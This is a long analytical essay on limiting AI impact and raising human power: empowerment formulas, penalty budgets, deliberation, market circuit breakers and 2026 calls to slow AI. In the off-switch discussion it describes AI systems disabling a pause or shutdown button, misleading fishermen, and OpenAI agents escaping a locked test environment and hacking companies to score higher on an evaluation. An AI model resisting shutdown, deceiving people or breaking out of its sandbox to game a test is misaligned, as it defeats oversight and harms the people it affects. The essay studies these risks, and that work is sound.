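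In the discussion below Vika's post, one reader asks how a penalty that doesn't include human values could distinguish between running over a person, some pigeons and some cats. Turner replies that he mainly wants to stop AI systems from seizing power, and he thinks a general penalty could do that. He expects that an AI would need to know more about what people value to prevent other harms completely. He adds that a penalty based on the AI's own abilities would never apply to the AI breaking a vase on the other side of the planet.

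Freedoms also conflict. A factory's freedom to dump waste in a river reduces other people's freedom to swim in it. If the AI may not reduce anyone's options, it can't help either side, and whoever already has the advantage keeps it. In 1800, such a limit would have stopped an AI from helping to abolish slavery, because slaveholders would have lost options.

Laws often take away a small freedom to protect a larger one. Suppose a ban on drink-driving takes an option worth 1 from each of 100 people and gives each of them safety worth 3. Each person gains 2, so the plain total rises by 200. But if the AI also deducts 5 for every point lost, as in the repaired formula, it subtracts 500 and rejects the ban. It could avoid this mistake by adding up each person's gains and losses before applying the deduction, but then a large gain in comfort could again offset the loss of a vote.

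A budget also has to cover every AI that affects the same people. If ten systems each removed 10% of the options that remained, people would be left with about 35% of their original options (0.9¹⁰). The systems could share a single budget, but the fastest one might use it up before the others acted. Dividing the budget in advance would prevent this, but some authority would still have to trace each loss to the system that caused it, which would be hard when the systems act together.

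### The cost of the calculation

Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world, because it requires computing the reachability between every pair of states. A world described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. They propose using a sample of representative states instead, which might work if the sample included the states people later turned out to want.

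Using the Mitelut formula requires forecasting every affected person's goals, possibly over decades. Mitelut and colleagues accept that a perfect calculation may be impossible, and that even a rough one would slow AI systems down and rule out some useful solutions. They hope the demands of the calculation might naturally slow AI development. But customers could switch to rival systems that skip the calculation, unless a law required every system to do it.

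### Human rights as a limit

Mitelut and colleagues suggest that an AI could check its recommendations against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, instead of forecasting every goal. Their examples include the rights to equality, life and liberty, and freedom from slavery, arbitrary arrest and censorship. They add that an AI might keep the calculation manageable by concentrating on effects that harm the most fundamental rights.

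This would settle some of the difficulties in deciding which freedoms count. The declaration is a short list that people drew up for themselves, and ice cream isn't on it. A slaveholder can't claim slavery as a freedom, because Article 4 forbids it. Article 29 also allows laws to limit freedoms to protect others' rights, so an AI could support a ban on drink-driving.

Researchers would first have to turn the articles into rules a computer could apply. Mitelut and colleagues cite Richens and co-authors (2022), who define harm with causal models and argue that an AI must reason about what would otherwise have happened. That raises the question of the baseline again. Judges can also spend years deciding whether a government has violated a right, and they often disagree. An AI that made thousands of decisions a day would have to settle such questions by itself or wait for a court.

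The more serious weakness is that the invented health service could pass the test. Nobody is arrested or censored, medical care improves, and elections take place on time. The most relevant right is in Article 21, under which everyone may take part in their country's government and the will of the people is the basis of its authority. This right isn't among the five that Mitelut and colleagues list as examples, although their summary mentions a right to political power. On a narrow reading, voters keep the Article 21 right as long as they can elect a parliament.

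On a broader reading, parliament must also be able to carry out what voters want. Designers could set a practical limit by forbidding the AI to make any change that officials couldn't reverse within, say, two years without its help. In the health service, the AI would have to keep the payment rules and staffing plans simple enough for the ministry to run. The service would probably be less efficient, but parliament could reopen its rural hospitals. Applying such a rule wouldn't require counting everyone's options, and people could test it by reversing a change now and then.

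Rights set a minimum, so they offer little protection against losses above it. An AI could close half of a country's small hospitals, theatres and local newspapers without violating anyone's rights. A budget would cover such losses but be much harder to calculate.

### Who sets the limit?

Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that the question of who may decide how much agency people give up is political. Yet they want AI systems to increasingly take over judging how actions affect agency, because people won't be able to follow the consequences of very complex actions. People would then rely on the AI to tell them how much freedom it had taken from them. Independent auditors could check some of its figures, but if they needed another AI to do so, they would have to rely on that AI's judgment in the same way.

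Nobody could correct a permanent limit if it proved mistaken, but if parliament could change the limit, voters might gradually give away their freedom. Suppose that the AI uses up its 10% budget each year and truthfully explains how many lives it could save by removing another 10% of people's remaining options. If parliament agreed every time, people would have about 35% of their options left after ten years, even though each vote was a free decision. Before each vote, members would need a record of everything lost since the first year, and enough time to consider what they wanted to keep.

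## Would it be better to make AI increase people's power?

A limit on how much freedom an AI may remove gives the AI no reason to add any. If the ministry's officials already don't understand how its hospitals work, an AI can leave them uninformed without breaking the limit. An AI whose goal was to increase people's power would have a reason to teach the officials, simplify the payment rules and help parliament reopen a rural hospital.

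If the measure of power is wrong, a goal of increasing people's power is also riskier than a limit. A limit based on that measure forbids some harmless actions and allows some harmful ones, but an AI with the goal will work hard to raise the measure even when doing so doesn't give people more power.

### Options in bits

Most work on this idea starts from empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later situation:

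empowerment = largest possible value of (uncertainty about the later situation − uncertainty left once an observer knows the actions)

Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with doors to four rooms. If she picks a door at random, an observer needs two yes-or-no questions to find out where she went, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. An observer who knows which door she chose has no uncertainty left. Her empowerment is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 bits. When every action has a certain result, as here, the calculation reduces to counting outcomes:

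four rooms: log₂ 4 = 2 bits

two rooms: log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Suppose a person can choose among four doors, each leading to a different room. If someone locks two of the doors, she loses one bit of empowerment, or one yes-or-no choice. If a porter carries her to a random room whatever she does, she may still end up in any of the four, but her empowerment is zero. This makes empowerment a better measure than a simple count of possible futures. An AI might decide to reopen a rural hospital, for example, but that would add nothing to voters' empowerment.

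The measure doesn't account for what people care about, though. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give someone broad influence over things that serve none of her goals. A panel of ten light switches, for example, has 1,024 settings, or 10 bits, so an AI that had to choose between giving the woman the panel and unlocking the doors would give her the panel.

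### Counting goals instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed measuring how well people can reach a wide range of possible goals. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives most of the formulas from explicit axioms. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates C, the chance that she would reach it if she tried. Goals that take longer to reach count for slightly less. Then

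a person's power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …)

Squaring the chances rewards reliability. Designers could use any exponent above 1, but Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. If the only goals are to be in one of four rooms, and delay doesn't matter, the two measures compare as follows.

| Situation | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|
| Four doors, each to its own room | 2 bits | 2 bits |
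| Two doors, each to its own room | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two doors, each leading at random to one of two rooms | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A random room whatever she does | 0 bits | −2 bits |

The AI doesn't need to know which goal a person has. This avoids a problem with the off-switch game, in which an AI loses its reason to consult people once it has learned what they want. Even if the AI were certain that voters preferred efficient hospitals, their ability to get care near home would still count. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could give more weight to goals people probably have. That would make the AI more useful, but it would also bring back some of that problem, because options that nobody currently wanted would lose protection.

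As with limits on lost options, trivial choices could outweigh important ones if the list of goals included enough trivial ones. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this danger and suggest deriving the goals from the possible states of the world, but those states also depend on how finely someone describes the world.

### Allowing for mistakes

Because C is the chance that a real person would succeed, it depends on how well she chooses. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the AI decides how many options to offer someone who usually picks the one she wants but makes more mistakes as the menu grows. If β measures how reliably she chooses, the best number of options is

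best menu size ≈ e^β − 1

An AI that maximised plain empowerment would offer as many options as possible. The table applies the formula to someone with β = 3.

| Options offered | Chance she gets the one she wants | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.9 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.1 bits |

With a menu of 19, she gets the wrong thing nearly half the time. Many people would call that overwhelming, though Heitzig and Potham conclude that the AI would avoid overwhelming people. Anyone else who chooses fairly reliably would also get the wrong thing nearly half the time, because a formula with an exponent of 2 leads the AI to add options until the chance of success is close to a half. A higher exponent would shorten the menu.

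### Whose power, and how certain?

The AI adds up each person's shortfall in power and tries to make the total small. In the simplest version, the shortfall is 1 for someone with no power, ½ for someone with 1 bit of power, and ¼ for someone with 2 bits. An extra bit therefore reduces the total more when it goes to someone with less power.

Suppose two villagers have 1 bit of power each. Each has a shortfall of ½, so the total shortfall is 1. If the AI takes away one villager's last choice, her shortfall alone becomes 1, so nothing the AI gives the other villager can bring the total below where it started. Heitzig and Potham chose this version partly for that reason. However, the protection disappears with three villagers. Their total starts at 1½, and the AI can reduce it almost to 1 by taking away one villager's last choice and making the other two very powerful.

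The 2026 paper includes a setting, ξ, for how strongly inequality counts. Gains to k other people cannot make up for the loss of one person's last bit if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

ξ must therefore be about 20 to keep the gains of a million others from outweighing one villager's loss. The AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

Risk counts against a plan in a similar way. Suppose one plan gives a person 2 bits for certain, and another gives her an equal chance of 4 bits or none. Both plans average 2 bits, but the second plan's expected shortfall is (1/16 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.53, so it is worth only about 0.9 bits. The formula also penalises plans that give people a lot of power at one time and little at another, though it gives less weight to later times.

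Heitzig and Potham have the AI choose higher-scoring actions more often, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the formula surely omits something important about power. Designers could also use the score as a limit, allowing the AI to help its users only in ways that don't reduce people's expected power.

### Would it let people switch it off?

An AI with this goal would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay makes reaching her goal worth 1% less. Their formula gives a score of 0.89 for obeying at once, 0.96 for asking her to confirm once, and slightly less than 0.96 for asking twice. The AI therefore asks once, although the 2025 paper says twice. If each step of delay made reaching her goal worth 10% less, obeying at once would score higher than asking.

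When an action is irreversible, waiting also keeps the person's choice open longer. The AI still obeys eventually, because an order that never takes effect gives her no power. But in the worked example, the AI has promised to obey and gives no weight to her power afterwards. Heitzig and Potham find that a more patient AI asks for confirmation more often, so a very patient one might be slow to let anyone do something permanent.

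The AI would also have a reason to make binding promises, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond. In the health service, for example, it might promise to reopen any hospital that parliament voted to reopen.

The results on switching the AI off are less reassuring. In a toy model, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. A pause button gives her one more choice, worth 1 bit, but pressing it loses the 10 bits that the AI provides. The AI leaves the button working only if the chance that she will press it is below about 1 in 11 at each step. In most cases it disables a second button that would destroy it, because its help would then be gone for good. For pausing, the approximate rule is

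highest tolerated chance of a pause ≈ 1 ÷ bits of power that the AI adds

If the AI added 50 bits, it would tolerate a chance of only about 2%. The more people depended on such an AI, the harder it would be to switch off.

Heitzig and Potham propose designing the AI to plan as if it might break down or turn against people, though they haven't tested this. The AI would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it too much, perhaps by training human planners for the health service.

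The formula also places no limit on the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI doing research might share all its findings and still gain more power than people, because only it could understand some of them. It might even mislead people about one another if that helped them reach their goals, for example by telling fishermen that everyone else was respecting the catch limit so that they would too. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it would happen only when it raised people's measured power, but anyone who shares Sparrow's worry about domination would object to it.

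These are mostly calculations about very simple situations. The only simulation is in the 2025 paper, where a robot shares a small grid with one human who cannot open a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without knowing where the human wanted to go. The simulation had only one human, so it couldn't test the rules about inequality.

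### Does everyone want more power?

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, makes a bolder case for having AI increase people's power. He argues that almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence, so an AI can give people power and leave them to use it, without needing a detailed model of human values. He adds that the values least connected to power are the ones most likely to change over time, so building today's version of them into an AI would be dangerous.

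One objection is that an AI designed to increase people's power would keep their options open even when they wanted to close them. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and co-authors in which an assistant tried to increase the choices of a "leader" agent. The assistant opened doors and got out of the leader's way when it planned far enough ahead, but when it planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the leader from entering a narrow tunnel that offered few choices but had a large reward at the end. People often limit their own choices on purpose, as when they have a child or join a monastery.

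A commenter makes a similar point about money, arguing that the AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell accepts that long-term thinking favours saving. He suggests matching the AI's patience to people's and using learned human values for the short term, which is presumably why his title includes "almost". But an AI that uses learned values to decide when people should stop saving needs some of the detailed knowledge that his proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

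The same commenter worries that the AI might make people hungrier for power, since ambitious people accumulate more of it. Cannell replies that a superhuman AI could enrich people more effectively by creating wealth itself than by brainwashing them into creating it. This reasonably answers the fear of brainwashing, but the AI would do the work while people receive the results, as in the health service. He also expects the AI to eventually try to change people's minds in some ways, and thinks the changes would probably be in their long-term interest. People who value friendship or fun for its own sake might disagree.

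Cannell concedes that an AI seeking power for people would begin much like one seeking power for itself, because both would first need resources and knowledge. It would be very hard to tell the two apart by what they said or did, so he recommends testing them in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings. He also thinks people wouldn't need to be able to correct an AI that had the right goal, but they would be relying on the same tests to know it had that goal.

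### Helping one person at another's expense

Most experiments involve one assistant and one user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes, and trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

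| What the assistant could do | Goal: empower the user | Goal: help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. Some stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did nothing for the user. These assistants took nothing away from the bystander, which counts as disempowered only because a random assistant would sometimes have freed it by accidentally moving the box.

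Assistants that tried to empower the user did less harm overall, especially when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues think this is because these assistants expected the bystander to move at random and planned around it, while the other assistants treated its movements as interference with the user's goal.

In another test, the assistant tried to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, this improved the bystander's position in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so a company selling personal assistants would have a commercial reason to ignore bystanders. With millions of loyal assistants in use, most people could lose more as bystanders than they gain as users.

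### An assistant that knows when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. The assistant learns to write only the predictable part of a program and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. Each training example uses the longest continuation of a program whose probability, as estimated by a language model, is above a threshold.

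Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary one that could write up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. They used each for 15 minutes without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
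| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The empowering assistant gave each programmer about a third as much text to check, based on the number of suggestions multiplied by their length. In separate tests with another language model in the programmer's role, the success rate was on average nearly three times as high with this method as with assistants trained on ordinary examples. All the tests used competition-style problems, and Ellis and colleagues say real code may be harder to predict.

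The method treats a decision as important if the AI cannot predict it. That works for code, where the predictable parts are often tedious, but a vote can be both predictable and important. An AI using this method would stop to let parliament decide less often as its forecasts of parliament improved, much as in the off-switch game.

The setting in the human study also allowed the AI to do more than the obvious. By the paper's formula, the threshold was a probability of about 6%, compared with 80% in the main simulated tests. Ellis and colleagues chose this setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it, so the programmers may have liked having some decisions made for them.

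### More options, but how much time?

A woman choosing among four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment whether she has one second or a month to decide. The basic measure therefore gives an AI no reason to slow down.

Heitzig and Potham's measure could do better because it allows for human mistakes. Their 2025 paper lets people's reliability vary with the situation, so an AI that knew people chose better with more time would have a reason to give them time. But in their model, the AI and each person take one action at every step, so the AI never acts faster than people do. To represent Aguirre's slow chief executive, designers would have to let her act on only one step in fifty.

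They would also have to decide how long a step is. Suppose a cabinet is choosing among five plans for the health service. It picks the plan it really wants 40% of the time if it has to choose in an afternoon (β = 1), and 83% of the time if it has a month to think (β = 3). By the formula, the extra time raises the cabinet's power from −0.3 to 1.8 bits. If each step of delay makes a goal worth 1% less, waiting is worthwhile for up to about 72 steps. An AI that counted in days would therefore give the cabinet its month, but one that counted in minutes would give it little over an hour.

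Designers could solve this by measuring delay in human time. It is harder to account for the time people need to work out what they want. The formula measures how likely people would be to reach each goal if they had it, but leaves out the discussions through which they discover which goal they have. An AI could offer a family excellent care for the grandmother, either in a care home or at home, with both available on Monday. The family could get either, but might need until spring to know which they wanted. Each new option also gives people more to decide, so an AI that kept adding options could increase both a cabinet's measured power and its backlog.

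## Could change be slowed to a pace at which people can decide?

A cabinet with a growing backlog needs either fewer questions or more time for each. More time can also change what leaders decide. In the interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025), MacAskill gives the example of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, said that with only 24 hours they would probably have taken much more aggressive and riskier actions. If a century's events had happened in a decade, the crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, but the people making the decisions would not have thought any faster.

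### Waiting before anything irreversible

A legislature could forbid an AI from taking certain irreversible actions, such as demolishing a hospital or deleting the only copy of its records, until people had considered them. Under a waiting period, the AI would announce its plan and go ahead after, say, 90 days unless the legislature objected. Under an approval rule, it could not act until the legislature agreed.

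Financial exchanges already use automatic pauses, and one of them helped to end the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). They found that it began when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund's program sold them at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Within 13 minutes, offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

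At that point, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that this safeguard took effect when a cascade of automatic orders would have moved the price more than six index points, and that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning, and the price steadied and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. It has an interest in saying so, but the regulators' timeline fits that account.

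The pause covered only one market. Some shares and funds that traded elsewhere kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event.

Other market pauses have gone badly. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell 7% twice in the first week, and the regulator suspended the rule, saying it had done more harm than good (*China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, Fortune, 2016). Analysts blamed trigger levels that were too low and too close together. The first halt gave investors a reason to sell before the second one trapped them,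 although later research on price movements during the day disputes that they did.

The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) describes a morning when E-mini futures fell 5%, the most the rules allowed, before the stock market opened. Automatic rules then halted trading 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that, according to the SEC's study, trading rules and opening procedures made the volatility worse.

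A pause on social change would be harder to design than any of these.

| What a pause needs | Futures exchange | AI-run health service |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | The price leaves a set range | People disagree about which changes matter |
| Someone who can stop everything | One exchange handles all trading in the contract | Hospitals, suppliers and several AI systems act separately |
| Little harm while it lasts | Traders wait five seconds | Patients may wait months for better care |
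| A way to restart | An auction sets a new price | People may still disagree when the time is up |

A five-second pause is long enough for traders and their programs to send new orders, but too short for a debate. The pause worked because buyers already knew roughly what the contracts were worth to them. Voters deciding whether to keep a rural hospital may need time to find out what they want.

Whether a waiting period protects people's say also depends on how many proposals they face. Suppose the AI proposes 20 irreversible actions a month and parliament can properly consider five. Under a waiting period, the other 15 go ahead because nobody had time to object. Under an approval rule, they are held back, and the backlog reaches 180 after a year. The approval rule protects people's say better, but ministers will be tempted to clear the backlog by signing proposals without considering them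 properly. Parliament could instead limit the AI to five such proposals a month, although the AI would then choose which proposals members saw.

A rule about irreversible actions would also miss many of the decisions that worried Kulveit and Mitelut. An AI might reasonably class the closure of a hospital ward as reversible, because parliament has the legal power to reopen it the next day. If the surgeons then find jobs elsewhere and no one at the ministry remembers how the ward worked, the closure becomes hard to reverse, even though no one made an irreversible decision.

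Laws that expire on a set date might help with this. While discussing the legal status of AI systems, MacAskill imagines a legal framework that must end after two decades, after which people start again. A law that gave an AI control of hospital planning could also expire. Its supporters would have to win a vote to renew it, and officials would have a date by which to prepare an alternative. But if officials had prepared nothing, legislators would have to renew the law to keep the hospitals running.

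### Keeping deliberation away from competition

A country that makes its AI wait may fall behind one that doesn't. Christiano proposes separating deliberation from competition. He argues that people who are competing hand work to whichever AI is available first and take up whichever ideas spread best, whereas people who can deliberate freely hand work over only when they trust an AI's judgement more than their own. Rivals could agree to stop competing until they knew what they wanted, but they would have to halt much of their economic development as well as any fighting, because growth can give one side an advantage later.

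Christiano would rather let AI systems compete on people's behalf. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals, and each has an intent-aligned AI that earns money and keeps its owner safe. Alice and Bob spend the next ten or twenty years talking, reading and changing their minds at an ordinary human pace. When they know what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the wealth and influence the AIs have built up. Neither has to slow down technology, because taking time to think no longer makes them fall behind in the competition.

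He doesn't expect the separation to be complete. Alice has to talk to Bob to settle their differences, and Bob's AI could help him manipulate her. They could deliberate apart, but they would learn less from each other and might be enemies when they met again. The competition could also spoil their negotiations. If Bob's AI won in the first year, Bob would have little reason to offer Alice the fair compromise that both would have accepted before they knew who would win.

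Alice and Bob could protect themselves by making an agreement early. Christiano's best guess is that people would reach such agreements quickly and then take years or decades over the rest. AI systems would presumably do much of the negotiating, so people's time to deliberate would depend on an agreement they had hardly any time to consider.

Competition also corrects some bad thinking. A society that consistently misjudges facts tends to lose money, wars or citizens to its neighbours. One critic suspects that good habits of reasoning spread largely for this reason and would decay without competition. Christiano guessed that failures of deliberation might lose humanity about a fifth of what the future could be worth, and the critic guessed more than half. Neither guess is based on data, but if the critic is right, a long period of thought protected from competition could leave people thinking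 worse.

Two books by philosophers, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describe a more ambitious version called the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling distant galaxies. Most people would live ordinary lives in the meantime. MacAskill thinks a true long reflection is unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

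The economist Robin Hanson objects that somebody would have to stop every group that wanted to go ahead early. That would take something like a world government, which might be reluctant to declare the reflection finished.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a machine to slow change in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and would help end disease and scarcity. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to give up control within 200 years.

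Goertzel's proposal would give people two centuries to think, but they would live under the kind of master that Sparrow objects to, with no guarantee that their conclusions would count. The Nanny would avoid actions that it predicted a majority would oppose, so its restraint would depend on how well it understood people. At the end, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than back to a human government.

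The time limit might also fail. MacAskill points out that past attempts to make a society's values permanent decayed because rulers died and their followers came to believe something slightly different. An AGI's goals could have many backup copies, with error correction to stop them from drifting, so if the designers made a mistake in the clause about leaving, the restrictions could last indefinitely.

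### Slowing the development of AI

Governments could delay building a powerful AI instead of relying on one to hold back change. In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Dickens argues for a global moratorium on superintelligence even if researchers learn to align it. By post-alignment problems he means dangers that would remain even with aligned AI, including gradual disempowerment, AI-assisted coups, mass unemployment, moral error and the mistreatment of animals or AI systems. A single unsolved problem could ruin the future, so solving most of them might not help much. A pause would give people more time to work on all of them.

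Dickens thinks it wouldn't work to build an aligned superintelligence first and hold the long reflection afterwards, with its help. If developers give the AI fixed values, people have to settle the moral questions before it is switched on. If developers make it corrigible, people can keep changing its goals, but whoever gets to it first can use it to take over the world. He allows that some design might avoid both problems, such as a corrigible AI under impartial government, but he thinks any such design is a long way off.

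One reader answers that a superintelligence aligned with a person's considered values would solve every problem on the list from that person's point of view. That would leave a power struggle over whose values it had, rather than an intellectual puzzle. The reply in the discussion is that power-hungry people tend to win such struggles, so it would be better to avoid this one. Both sides seem partly right. The reader shows that the problems are more closely connected than Dickens's list suggests, but someone who lost the struggle would have no say, however well the AI understood the winner.

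Dickens concedes that a worldwide pause may be impossible, and he isn't certain that campaigning for one is the best use of effort. But he expects a pause to be easier than solving every problem in a short time. Another reader, who lobbies politicians in Arizona, thinks nobody can judge this without asking legislators, and reports some success with all three legislators approached so far.

The timing of a pause also matters. Some alignment researchers argue that they learn by working with the most capable systems, and that a pause would confine them to models they already know how to manage. One commenter on Dickens's essay would prefer to pause later, when AI could speed up work on the remaining problems, and would take more care to keep the pause from concentrating power. Each month of a later pause would be more valuable, but governments would be trying to stop a system that firms and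 armies already relied on.

People also have to use the time to decide. In 1974, biologists agreed to postpone some experiments in genetic engineering. They met seven months later at Asilomar in California, drew up safety rules and allowed most of the work to resume. The pause achieved its aim, but the organisers confined the meeting mostly to laboratory safety and left out wider questions, such as whether people should alter human genes. A pause on AI could end the same way, with safer systems and no public decision about how much to hand over to them.

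### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Most people who called for slower AI development in 2026 wanted time for safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the event that prompted many of them. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that development might have to slow so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

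A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By early August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories feared that companies under intense competitive pressure would soon automate AI research.

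The AI workers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the tools would be available if a slowdown became necessary. Without such tools, each company is in a prisoner's dilemma. It might prefer that everyone slowed down, but if it slows down alone, it loses customers and researchers to rivals and the technology arrives almost as soon.

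In September, Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever others did, and that Altman promised to match this.

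Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that no industry-wide slowdown was needed, since his company had delayed a model voluntarily. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

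By early October, no government had imposed a slowdown. Six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The firmest action came from OpenAI, which had again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI would therefore decide when to restart, using a technical test that a benevolent AI that broke no rules would easily pass.

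| Proposal | What people would use the time for |
|---|---|
| Long reflection | Deciding what future they want |
| Dickens's moratorium | Safety, and questions about power and values |
| Altman's remarks in July | Making society more resilient to new capabilities |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Mainly letting safety and security measures catch up |
| Amodei's three steps | Mainly safety |
| OpenAI's pauses | Safety |

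If a treaty let governments verify a slowdown for safety, they could also use it to give parliaments time to catch up. But governments would have to want that time, and an unfinished debate is a less persuasive reason for delay than a company being hacked.

Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down his forest. The hobbits in the story try to hurry Treebeard rather than slow the army.

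### Helping people deliberate faster

AI might help people make collective decisions faster. The best-known experiment used a five-step system called the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who held that people can settle political questions fairly by exchanging reasons.

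1. Members of a small group each write down their view on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared position.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the winner of a simulated election.
4. The members read the winning draft and criticise it.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write a revised statement.

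More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and rated it clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms rather than simply repeating the majority's view. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population.

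Equal quality would have given 50%, so the machine's advantage in quality was modest. Its larger advantage is that it can serve thousands of groups at once. But the members never spoke to one another, and their agreements had no consequences. People may compromise more easily on a statement than on the closure of their own hospital.

Later projects have been closer to real politics. In 2024, Taiwan's government brought together about 450 citizens online to discuss fraudulent advertisements. Software moderated their small groups, and parliament passed a law against online fraud within months. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas for the area, and organisers used AI to sort and summarise the results. Neither project had a comparison group, so nobody knows how much the AI contributed.

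People may also refuse to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about deliberation supported by AI were less willing to join and expected lower quality than those who read about deliberation run by humans. If reluctant people stay away, the views of those who trust AI will count for more.

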